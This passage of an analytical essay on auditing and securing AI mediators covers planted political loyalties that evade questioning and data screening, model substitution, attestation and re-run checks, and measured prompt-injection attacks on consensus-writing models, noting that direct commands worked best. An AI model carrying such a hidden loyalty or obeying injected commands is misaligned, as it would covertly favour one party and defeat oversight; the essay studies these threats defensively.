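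The researchers questioned the finished models in five ways. None of these methods revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. The 17% figure is the relevant one for disputing parties because they can usually name whom they suspect the model of favoring.

Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in various proportions, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was:

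| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in the sample | Conversations given the highest rating | Of these, actually planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | about 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

This is an advantage over questioning, because one confirmed discovery is enough to start an investigation. But in each sample, the screen gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the expected number of planted conversations, and also to two harmless ones. If about 2% of harmless conversations received that rating, a collection of a million would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If the collection also contained 1,000 planted conversations and the screen detected 40% of them, only about one alarm in 50 would be genuine.

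The planted material in this experiment was also unusually conspicuous because it encouraged political violence. Examples meant to make a mediator favour Egypt might each be a polite, reasonable discussion of water law. The bias would lie in the pattern across the examples, so screening one document at a time would probably miss it. Auditors from both sides could look for such patterns by comparing how the fine-tuning examples resolve similar disputes when different countries hold the same position.

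Data may also pass screening and still alter a model's conduct. Lamerton and Roger cite recent research suggesting that attackers could design training data to evade screening entirely. A party also cannot safely assume that a small amount of suspicious material is harmless because the rest is clean. When Lamerton and Roger added more ordinary conversations while keeping the amount of planted material about the same, the planted share fell from 12.5% to 3.125%, but the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% of the conversations meant to trigger it, compared with 61.5% before.

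*Subliminal Learning*, which Lamerton and Roger cite, found that a model can pass on behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data it generates. If a vendor trained a mediator on another model's answers, the parties should therefore ask which model wrote them and whether either side distrusts its developer. The EU template requires vendors to name such models if they are on the market.

Unbalanced training data does not necessarily produce a biased mediator. Fine-tuning can offset a slant from pretraining, and a model may perform equally well for people whom its data under-represent. The Habermas Machine is a partial example. Its training sample included too few people over 65, but Tessler and colleagues report that it performed as well with a sample chosen to represent the population as with less representative groups. They add that it needs separate tests on particular groups, because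 a good overall result could hide poor predictions for older people.

A party can use what it finds in the training data to decide what to test. If Amharic makes up a tiny share of the text, Ethiopia should run more swap tests in Amharic. If most of the fine-tuning examples come from American lawyers, both countries should check how the mediator handles disputes between states. Whether the imbalance matters depends on how it affects the mediator's proposals.

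### A large opaque model or a small approved one

Some parties will have to choose between a large model whose pretraining data they cannot inspect and a smaller one trained only on data that both sides have approved. The most capable models come from companies that disclose little, while the best-documented ones come mostly from smaller or public projects.

A small model is much easier to verify because the parties can muster the computing power to repeat its training. The computation needed is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so training a model with 1.4 billion weights on 30 billion tokens takes about 1/25,000 as much as training one with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. If the small model took a week to train on a single chip, the large one would take about 480 years on the same chip. The parties could also train the small model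 together on a machine they both trusted. They would then know what went into it and not need a record from the vendor.

The main drawback is that if each side can veto sources, too little text may remain to train a capable model. Starting from an existing small model does not solve the problem, because its pretraining may be as secret as a large one's. Blankvoort and colleagues give the example of Bielik, a Polish model fine-tuned from one made by the French company Mistral. Under the EU rules, a summary for a modified model covers only the data used for the modification, so Bielik's summary cannot show what data Mistral used.

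In the Habermas Machine, a small ranking model outperformed a large general-purpose one, which is encouraging evidence that a small model need not be worse. Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because the small model had learned from people's rankings of statements, while the large one had only instructions.

The result dates from 2024 and may no longer hold, because general-purpose models have improved greatly since then. Developers can also fine-tune a large model on the same kind of rankings, which would remove the small model's main advantage. Before accepting either model, the parties should have both predict how people from each side would rank a set of drafts, then compare the errors for each side separately. A small model that is slightly less accurate overall but equally accurate for both sides may be the better choice.

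They can also divide the work between models. In a system like the Habermas Machine, the ranking model largely determines which draft wins, so approved training data would be most valuable there. Large models from two vendors could write the drafts. If one vendor's drafts all favoured Egypt, the other's would still be available, and the parties could read the finalists themselves. The large models would still need testing, since they might be biased in the same way.

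For an ordinary commercial dispute, where the main worry is accidental bias, a large model that has passed both parties' tests is probably the better choice. A small ranking model trained on approved data becomes more attractive when a party suspects the vendor or its government, if the model predicts both sides' preferences well enough. In a dispute like the one over the Nile, a small model may not be able to handle thousands of pages of treaties and river data. Egypt and Ethiopia would then have to use a large model for at least part of the work, even though they couldn't verify everything that went into it.

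## Confirming which model is running and sharing control of it

Egypt and Ethiopia could spend months auditing a mediator, approve it, and then receive their replies from a different model. They could not tell from the service's name, because the operator can call it anything. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the text from 11 was statistically incompatible with the original weights. Companies have a financial reason to make such changes, since a smaller model, or one with weights rounded to fewer digits, costs much less to run.

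Replies can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a software fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault stopped the system from choosing the most probable words, and some English prompts received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A fault that shifted a proposed price by a few dollars would be much harder to spot.

A party can compare the service's answers with those of the approved model. But *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that similar models behave much alike, and that checks on outputs alone often fail against realistic substitution. An operator who switched models only for the final proposal would pass nearly all such checks. Five methods provide stronger evidence:

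| Method | What it can establish | What a party still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file is identical to the one the auditors examined | The operator's word that the machine uses that file |
| Attestation | Which software and model a machine has loaded | The chip's manufacturer, and everyone with physical access to the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | A particular reply came from particular weights and inputs | The mathematics, and the software that checks the proof |
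| Secure multi-party computation | A result is correct although nobody revealed their inputs | Its own machine, or, if outsiders do the work, that they do not collude |
| Re-running | Logged replies match the approved model | The logs, and the machine that does the re-run |

### Fingerprints and attested machines

At the end of an audit, both sides' teams can calculate a cryptographic hash of everything that affects the mediator's replies: the weights, the operator's instructions, the serving software, its settings and the reference documents. Any later change to these files would change the hash. The vendor can publish the hash of its weights without disclosing the weights. But an operator could publish the approved hash and run different files.

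Attestation links the hash to the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current hardware. For a mediator, the steps would be:

1. The processor starts the mediator in an isolated part of memory and encrypts it with keys that the machine's operator never holds.
2. It calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
3. It signs the hash, along with a random number that the party has just sent, using a key that only that chip holds. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
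4. The graphics chip that runs the model provides a similar report about itself.
5. The party checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with its list from the audit.
6. Only then does the party send its submission, encrypted so that only the isolated software can read it.

The encryption also covers the model's working memory and its replies, so the operator cannot read the caucuses. Many companies already offer language models on such hardware, and many workloads slow down only slightly, according to *πCreds* (2026).

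The signed report covers only what the machine loaded at the start. If the machine receives the operator's instructions or a set of treaties later, the attested software has to check their hashes before using them. The parties also need to read that software, because an attested program could still contain a command that lets the operator replace the model.

Attestation is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. *PAL\*M* (2026), which presents a system for attesting facts about models, assumes that the Intel processor and the NVIDIA chip work as described. It excludes physical attacks, such as swapping the graphics chips or inserting a device between the processor and its memory. *πCreds* reports that inserting such a device can extract the signing key in practice, which makes the signed reports worthless. Attestation would therefore protect Ethiopia fairly well from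 an employee working remotely, but not from a government that can enter the building.

### Proofs and shared calculations

With a cryptographic proof, the parties don't have to trust a chip. The operator runs the model and attaches to each reply a proof that the approved weights produce that reply from the given input. The proof can be zero-knowledge, which means a party can check it without learning anything about the weights.

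Generating these proofs takes too long to be practical for a language model. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 600-token proposal would take about 18 days, and mediation would probably require a much larger model. Proofs take far less computation for small programs, such as the one that counts the predicted rankings in a system like the Habermas Machine.

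Whoever produces the proof still sees both parties' secrets. Secure multi-party computation addresses this by letting several machines calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another. Suppose the seller and the buyer want the midpoint between their limits of $80 and $100. Each has a machine, and the machines use arithmetic that wraps back to 0 after 999, so 1,180 becomes 180.

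| | Seller's machine holds | Buyer's machine holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's limit, split at random | 37 | 43 | 80 |
| Buyer's limit, split at random | 912 | 188 | 1,100, which becomes 100 |
| Sum | 949 | 231 | 1,180, which becomes 180 |

The midpoint is half of 180, or $90. While the machines were adding, neither could learn the other party's limit, because a single share is a random number. But once the seller sees the result, she can work out that the buyer's limit is $100, because she knows her own is $80. The method hides everything except what the answer implies, so the parties need to choose a question whose answer reveals little. For example, they could calculate only whether their limits overlap.

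A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word, and shared calculation requires the machines to exchange messages for most of them. The method therefore suits a small program that compares limits or counts votes better than a model that writes proposals. It also cannot stop a party from entering a false limit.

### Re-running the mediator's work

The parties can also check the mediator's work afterwards. The operator logs every exchange, and each side picks some at random and runs them again with its own copy of the approved model. If the operator altered a share *p* of the outputs, and a re-run always exposes an altered one, the chance that *n* random re-runs will find at least one is

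Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the operator altered 5% of outputs, re-running 60 at random would catch at least one altered output with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 0.95. If it altered 1%, the parties would need 299 re-runs for the same probability. But an operator who wanted to help one side might alter only the final proposal. If that were one output in 1,000, a random sample of 60 would include it only 6% of the time. The parties should therefore re-run every formal proposal and randomly sample the other outputs.

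The comparison is complicated because the same model usually doesn't produce the same text every time it gets the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer kept three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two 0.4s first, the total would be 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the machine is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable word, and produced 80 different texts.

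Special software can remove this variation on identical machines, so parties who buy the same equipment for the mediation and the re-runs could insist on an exact match. For other cases, Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that tolerates rounding:

1. The operator and the checker use the same seed, a number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random noise.
2. At each step, the operator's machine adds this noise to the model's score for every possible token and outputs the token with the highest total.
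3. The checker feeds the logged reply into its own copy of the model, recreates the noise and calculates which token should have won at each step.
4. Where the two differ, the checker measures the gap:

Gap = total for the expected token − total for the logged token

Suppose the checker expects "90", which had a total of 7.20. Rounding could explain the difference if the log contains "91", which had 7.19, but almost certainly not if it contains "98", which had 4.10. The checker follows the logged text throughout, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

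In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method reliably detected heavily rounded weights within 300 tokens, while subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000. Those figures come from averaging the gaps over many tokens, which works well for a persistent fault. A single altered price could disappear in the average, so anyone checking a mediator should also examine each large gap individually.

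The parties have to agree beforehand what counts as a correct run. For the largest of the three models, one legitimate program for running it differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately misconfigured setup did. The parties also need to share control of the seed. An operator who chose it alone could try 1,000 seeds and keep one that produced $98, and the re-run would still match. To prevent this, each party can pick a secret number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are public, the parties reveal the numbers and add them to make the seed.

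*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that an attacker could also falsify the logs, recording what the approved model would have produced while sending out something else. The paper suggests keeping hashes of all exchanges in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. A party could then save each reply it receives and check that the reply's hash appears in the ledger.

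Each side can re-run its own caucuses on its own machine if the vendor gives it the weights, as developers of open-weight models do for everyone. Proposals are harder to re-run because they draw on both caucuses, so Egypt cannot re-run one on its own machine without seeing what Ethiopia said in confidence. The parties need a machine they both trust for the proposals, which are the outputs that matter most.

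### Machines that neither side will accept from the other

A party that distrusts the United States has little reason to believe a signed report from an American chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into AI chips. Designing a chip together would not settle the matter, because *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure.

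Nuclear arms control has faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host country cannot reveal how it works, so they need a measuring device that both trust. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) divides the problem in two. The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that its readings are genuine. Each wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because whoever has it last could tamper with it. In caucus mediation, each party has both concerns, because it has secrets to protect and needs to know that the mediator is genuine.

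One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only whether it passed. Experts from Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing such instruments for plutonium in December 1997, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. Britain and Norway started work on another in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a battery-powered unit made from ordinary commercial components. It checks whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold. The team wrote its software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code, to find out which version a suspicious partner could check more easily. They tested the device on real plutonium, but they call it a research tool and expect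 it would be challenging to use in an actual inspection.

MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure for trusting the equipment itself:

1. Both countries design the device together and exclude any component that either of them does not fully understand.
2. The host checks several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle.
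4. Both test the chosen copy together before using it.

Suppose the host prepares ten copies and tampers with one. The inspector has a 10% chance of using it. If the host tampers with five, that chance rises to 50%, but the inspector is also more likely to take a tampered copy home to dismantle. If the inspector takes home one copy, the host that tampered with five would succeed 28% of the time. If the inspector takes home five, the host's chance of success is never above 10%, however many copies it alters.

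Parties to a mediation could buy ten identical servers and do the same. After dismantling a server, they would also have to find any tampering, which is hard because an AI chip contains billions of tiny components. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an open research problem. Random selection also does not help if the manufacturer has put the same flaw in every copy.

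### Checks that reveal no secrets

A more radical approach never records the secret. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain it with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two bags with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair. If Bob counts the same total in both, he can be confident that the bags held the same number of marbles, but he cannot tell what that number was.

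For warheads, the host secretly preloads a set of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. Neutrons passing through a genuine warhead then add the missing image, leaving a uniform pattern that reveals nothing. The inspector chooses at the last moment which set of detectors to use on which object, so a host who prepared a special set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught each time. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50% after one round and 95% after five. In computer simulations of the 2012 version, the comparison showed when someone had removed 800 grams of plutonium or replaced the plutonium with lead. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the later article in Nature, suggests that similar techniques could compare other kinds of confidential data.

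Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They consider the inspector's last-minute choice one of its most valuable parts, but they also identify a serious limit. The test shows that objects are identical to a reference warhead, so someone has to establish by other means that the reference is real. Otherwise, the reference and every object that matches it could be empty containers.

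Checks on a running model have the same limit. A matching hash, a valid attestation and a perfect re-run show that the parties are using the audited model. If the auditors missed a hidden allegiance, the model will still pass all of these checks.

Marleau and colleagues also observe that a failed test can leak information, because the pattern is then no longer uniform. A re-run could also leak information if it reported where a reply differed from the expected one. The machine should therefore report only "match" or "no match" to the parties, and keep the details for auditors approved by both.

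The comparison with arms control applies only to the checking equipment. A warhead detector does one simple thing and displays a single result, so experts can examine it completely. MacArthur and colleagues would exclude a component like a language model because nobody fully understands it. A page of its text can also carry far more hidden information than a detector's green light. This is another reason to have a small, separate program protect the secrets.

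### A data centre that both sides trust

Scher and Thiergart consider a mutually trusted data centre for checking AI agreements between states. Staff would live on site with little outside contact, and the facility would limit how much information could leave. In November 2024 they rated its feasibility as "Medium", meaning that it needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They also estimated that designing and building the facility would take one to six years.

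That estimate assumes political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and few disputes would attract that much effort. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also think the facility might need new AI chips, because existing ones may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

Checking an AI mediator requires much less equipment than checking compliance with a treaty on AI development. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The parties could put such a server in a locked room, secure it with seals and cameras from both sides, and let only approved messages leave. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend research on small clusters of chips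 that rivals can secure together, although much of the technology they discuss does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

Physical control would make up for some of attestation's weaknesses. Nobody could insert a device between the processor and its memory without breaking a seal in front of the other side's camera. A flaw planted in the chip would remain, but if the server's only outside connection were a channel that both sides monitored, whoever planted the flaw would find it hard to send in a command or get secrets out. The flaw could still act on its own, for instance by altering a result whenever a certain phrase appeared. The parties might notice this if they re-ran a sample of the computations on a second server with chips from another manufacturer.

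### Who decides what

A secure room does not settle who may change what is inside it. "Joint control" could mean many things, so the parties should divide it into specific decisions:

| Decision | What could go wrong if one side decided alone | A possible joint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting the model | It would pick the model that leans its way | Choose only among models that passed both sides' tests |
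| Writing the instructions | It could add a favourable assumption that looks technical | Both sides sign the full text, and the software refuses any other |
| Holding the keys | It could open the other side's caucus records | Divide each key so that neither side can use it alone |
| Approving updates | Earlier tests and audits would no longer apply | The old version runs until both sides sign the new one |
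| Reading the logs | It would learn the other side's limits | Each side reads its own caucuses, and both read the proposals |
| Stopping the process | It could end the talks whenever they went badly for it | Either side may pause for a fixed time, after giving a reason |

The parties can divide a key as the buyer and seller divided their limits, into two random-looking numbers that are useless on their own. But if one side loses its share or refuses to use it, nobody can open the records. A common alternative is to create three shares, any two of which can open the records, and give the third to a neutral body. The records can then be opened even if one share is lost, but the neutral body and one party could together read the other party's secrets. For caucus records, it is probably safer to require the key of the party whose secrets they contain.

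Updates need the most detailed rules, because the operator will sometimes have a good reason to hurry. If it discovered a security flaw in the serving software, for example, it would send both parties the old and new code with their hashes. Both would review the changes and repeat the agreed tests, and the machine would accept the new version only with both signatures. If the flaw was too dangerous to leave in place, the mediator would pause until they had finished, so an emergency would never give the operator a reason to install code that the parties had not seen.

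### One mediator, two mediators or a neutral host

These rules fit a single mediator that both parties hold jointly. They could instead each supply a mediator and require the two to agree, or ask a neutral body to host one for them:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One jointly held mediator | Both sides need to examine only one system | A bias that both sides miss affects every proposal |
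| Two mediators that must agree | Each side has a mediator it trusts | Each side's secrets pass through a model that its opponent chose |
| A neutral host | Neither side has the machine on its territory | Both sides depend on the host and its government |

Two mediators could each draft proposals, and both could judge every proposal against the agreed specification. In the sale, the seller's mediator might approve any price from $88 to $98, and the buyer's any price from $82 to $92. The parties would see only prices both approved, from $88 to $92, so each mediator would limit the other's bias. Human mediation offers some support for this. Menninga found that in civil wars, small mediation teams balanced between the two sides were more likely to produce an agreement.

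If each party supplies a mediator and both mediators must approve the price, each mediator needs both parties' limits to judge it. A buyer's model that was given the seller's limit could reveal it through the wording of its drafts. To prevent this, both mediators would have to run in a sealed machine, with a small program releasing only standard clauses and figures. Each party could also block agreement through its mediator. A seller, for example, could supply one that approved nothing below $99. And if both parties adapted the same underlying model, their mediators might agree because they shared a bias.

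A neutral host can guard the building, which attestation cannot do. If the attested software encrypts everything, the host does not need to read any submissions. The host still controls the electricity and the network, so it can stop the mediator, and either party may come to doubt its neutrality, as Sudan doubted Kenya's. The Open Skies Treaty lets countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before a flight to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors. Parties to a mediation could likewise claim the right to inspect the host's machine before each round of talks.

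For most commercial disputes, a neutral host with attested hardware is probably the most practical choice, because neither party has to build anything. A single machine in joint custody suits governments that can afford to guard it. Two mediators make the most sense for drafting from documents both sides can already see, because this puts no caucus secrets at risk.

### A veto protects a party and lets it stall

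MacArthur and colleagues note that either country can veto the design of an arms-control device, which gives the inspector's needs as much weight as the host's. A veto over a mediator protects the weaker party in the same way. If every update requires Ethiopia's signature, Egypt and the vendor cannot change the model on their own.

When both parties can veto updates to the mediator's software, the veto is worth more to the party that loses less by waiting. Suppose the mediator is about to propose a price of $90, which would give the buyer and the seller a gain of $10 each. Waiting costs the buyer $2 a week and the seller nothing. If the seller delays the proposal for four weeks by refusing to approve a security update, the buyer's gain falls to $2. The buyer would rather pay $97 now and gain $3, so the seller can use the veto to get an extra $7.

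Good rules preserve each party's veto over updates but give the parties less to gain from stalling. If one party refuses an update, the talks should normally continue with the approved version. When a security flaw forces a pause, both parties should have a deadline for objecting to the update. A technical expert they appointed beforehand then decides whether the update affects the mediator's proposals. If it does, the veto stands. Otherwise, the expert can sign on behalf of the party that is stalling.

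A party can still stall by walking out, which no rule should prevent in a voluntary process. But the parties can agree at the start that talks may continue with a human mediator if the software is unavailable for more than, say, two weeks, so that either party would gain much less by blocking it.

### What vendors and governments can still do

Two events in 2026 show why the parties' agreement with each other is not enough. In September, a US appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dispute arose because Anthropic was concerned that the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep the model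 from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised.

The court accepted that the fear was reasonable, but it did not find that Anthropic had tampered with anything. In a separate case, a federal judge in California had ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Still, if the Pentagon, with its money and legal powers, worries that a vendor in its own country could change a model against its wishes, a foreign ministry using the same vendor's service for mediation has more reason to worry.

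The other event was a US export-control order in June that forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models temporarily. A mediation that depended on one of them would have lost its mediator partway through, whatever the parties had signed. If the vendor's government had a stake in the dispute, it could use such an order, or the threat of one, to influence the timing of the talks.

Parties can reduce this leverage by keeping their own copy of the weights on a machine they control. The vendor then cannot alter the model remotely, and the talks can continue if the vendor withdraws its service. This is easy with an open-weight model, but with a closed model the parties would need a contract that places an encrypted copy in joint custody, and the vendor's government might forbid its export. A local copy would still have any bias the vendor trained into the weights, and the country where the machine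 is located could still seize it.

The parties should therefore decide in advance what happens if they lose access to the model. Each could keep current copies of the joint drafts and its own caucus records in a format readable without the vendor's software. A second model that has already passed both sides' tests could then take over, or a human mediator could continue from the last draft.

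## Stopping the parties from steering the mediator

A mediator with no bias of its own can still produce one-sided results if one party can influence it more easily than the other. Suppose it estimates each party's limit from that party's submission and proposes the midpoint. The seller would accept as little as $80 and the buyer would pay up to $100, so it should propose $90. But the seller's lawyers make her limit look like $92, while the buyer, who writes his own submission, makes his look like $98. The mediator proposes $95, which gives the seller $15 of the $20 gain. A swap test would not reveal the problem, because exchanging the parties' names leaves their arguments unchanged, and attestation would only confirm that the approved model was running.

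A party can steer a mediator by hiding instructions in its submission, by lying about the terms it would accept, or by wording a truthful submission to suit the model. Software can sometimes detect and delete hidden instructions, but a lie about acceptable terms looks the same as a true statement, and a party that tailors the wording of a truthful submission isn't cheating.

### Hidden instructions

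In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) measured how far one participant could shift a consensus statement by prompt injection. They reused opinions British participants had written for the Habermas Machine on policy questions beginning with "Should". In each group of three to six people, they replaced one opinion with an attack and asked a language model to write the group's statement. A classifier then labelled the statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous.

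The February 2026 revision of the paper covers three small models. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis, extends the work to seven models from six developers. The thesis measures the effect of an attack as follows:

Misalignment rate = pairs of statements with different labels / all pairs

Each pair consists of one statement written with the attack and one written without it. The thesis counted only cases in which the model had matched the majority view before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs. Evenly divided groups, whose original statements were ambiguous, were the most vulnerable:

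| Original statement | Became agreement after an attack in favour | Became disagreement after an attack against |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| Clearly on the opposite side | 58% | 35.3% |

Two opposed parties resemble an evenly divided group more than a lopsided one, so a mediator may face the harder case every time.

Direct commands to the model and assertions that no agreement was possible worked better than emotional appeals or invented experts and statistics. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the main weakness is that models do not reliably separate a participant's text from the operator's instructions. In the earlier paper, statements on education and the environment were easier to shift than those on public spending or infrastructure.

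The researchers also used the parties' 2024 manifestos to work out who would benefit from each shift. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring right-wing unionist parties, such as the Conservatives and Reform UK, succeeded more often than attacks favouring a group of left-wing, mostly pro-independence parties. The cause is unclear. The manifestos take sides on different questions, so the gap may come partly from the questions rather than the models. But if a mediator had this weakness, some parties would gain more than others from the same amount of cheating.

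Parties can test for this by planting the same type of attack first in one side's submission and then in the other's. If the attack moves proposals 12 points toward A but only 4 toward B, the mediator is unsafe for B, even if it passes every swap test on honest submissions. The parties should run this test on their own mediator, because the published rates come from small models writing a single statement, with no group vote afterwards.

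### How much the defences helped

Gudiño-Rosero defended one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, in three layers. First, a language model used as a detector replaced suspected attacks with a note that an opinion had been deleted. Next, other models reduced each remaining opinion to a label and a few bullet points, so the drafting model never received the participant's own words. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the drafting model to count the labels before writing.

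| Defences in place | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and training to count | 20.2% |

The detector caught 99.3% of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the rate fell by only about 10 points. Almost no attack text reached the drafting model, so it can hardly explain the remaining failures. More likely, the model was bad at judging the balance of ordinary opinions, especially when one was missing. This suggests the original 57.9% overstates the attacks' effect.

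Training the model to count helped most. Giving it a calculator instead of training it reduced the rate to 29.6%. Both results support leaving the count to an ordinary program, as the Habermas Machine does after its ranking model predicts each person's preferences.

Even when nobody attacked, the defences changed the position of about 15% of statements. In the earlier paper, this figure rose to at least 55% for groups with one particular balance of opinion, such as three people against and one in favour. When the defended model failed under attack, it usually made a clear position ambiguous rather than reversing it, which still harms a party with a strong case.

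Real attacks would also be harder to stop than the ones tested, which the researchers wrote themselves and limited to text that a person could read and recognise. Gudiño-Rosero warns that once a detector is public, attackers can study it and design text to get past it. The parties need to inspect the detector to verify it, but doing so also lets them practise against it. Each party could add its own secret detector for the other side's submissions. This would require a rule to stop the detector from flagging every good argument, such as having experts from both sides review flagged text instead of deleting it automatically.

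### Why parties have a reason to lie

Strategic misreporting means giving the mediator false information about one's own position, such as an inflated limit. Even a perfectly honest and secure mediator would face this problem, and many designs set it aside. For example, *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) simulates an AI mediator that proposes compromise texts, but leaves participants who misreport their preferences to future work.

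Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, his Nobel lecture, gives a simple example. A seller's limit is either $0 or $80, and a buyer's is either $20 or $100. Each knows only their own limit and considers the other's two possible limits equally likely. The mediator asks both for their limits and proposes the midpoint whenever a deal is worthwhile:

| | Buyer reports $20 | Buyer reports $100 |
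|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $80 | No deal | $90 |
| Seller reports $0 | $10 | $50 |

Suppose the seller's true limit is $0 and the buyer is honest. If the seller admits her limit, she gets $10 half the time and $50 half the time, an average of $30. If she claims $80, she gets nothing half the time and $90 half the time, an average of $45, so she does better by lying. Similarly, if the seller is honest, a buyer whose true limit is $100 gains an average of $45 by claiming $20, compared with $30 by being honest.

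If both lie, they lose a deal worth $100. If the buyer expects the seller always to claim $80, he does best by being honest, since a gain of $10 is better than none. Every sale is then made at $90. The rule treats both parties alike, but the one known for never admitting weakness gets nearly all the gain. In another equilibrium, each party with a weak position lies 60% of the time. They then reach a deal in only 36% of cases, although a deal is worthwhile in 75%.

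A better rule can remove the advantage of lying. In Myerson's version, the price is still $50 when both parties report weak positions. When only one does, the mediator sets the price at the other party's limit but allows the deal only five times out of six. A seller with a limit of $0 then averages $33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth. To achieve this, the mediator must block one in nine of the worthwhile deals.

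Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some such loss is unavoidable. They assumed that each party's limit could be anywhere in a range and that the two ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. No procedure can then have all four of these properties:

- Each party does best by being honest if the other is honest.
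- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.
- The sale goes ahead whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem also applies to more elaborate procedures. Suppose the parties bluffed under some procedure but still made every worthwhile deal. A mediator could then ask for their true limits, work out how each would have bluffed, and announce the deal that would have followed. Each party would do best by being honest, and every worthwhile deal would still be made, which the theorem rules out.

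If the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best procedure completes a sale only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. A seller with a limit of $80 and a buyer with a limit of $100 would therefore miss a $20 gain. The best procedure still captures about 84% of the total possible gain, because the deals it loses are the least valuable ones. To complete every worthwhile deal, an outsider would have to pay about $17 per negotiation, which is as much as the parties together would gain on average. Making participation compulsory could avoid that subsidy, but it would turn the mediator into an arbitrator.

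The mediator could also fix a price before hearing from either party and let each accept or refuse it. Neither would report a limit, so neither could lie about one. In this example, a fixed price of $50 captures 75% of the possible gain, not far below the best procedure. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that the parties lose at most half of the possible gain to private information if the seller's median limit is below the buyer's. A fixed price also keeps both limits secret from the mediator. But whoever chooses the price can favour a party, so the parties would have to agree on how to set it.

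### Whether real disputes are easier

The theorem describes a single sale between two calculating parties. Real disputes often involve repeated dealings, several issues and people who cannot work out which lie would serve them best, and any of these might reduce the loss.

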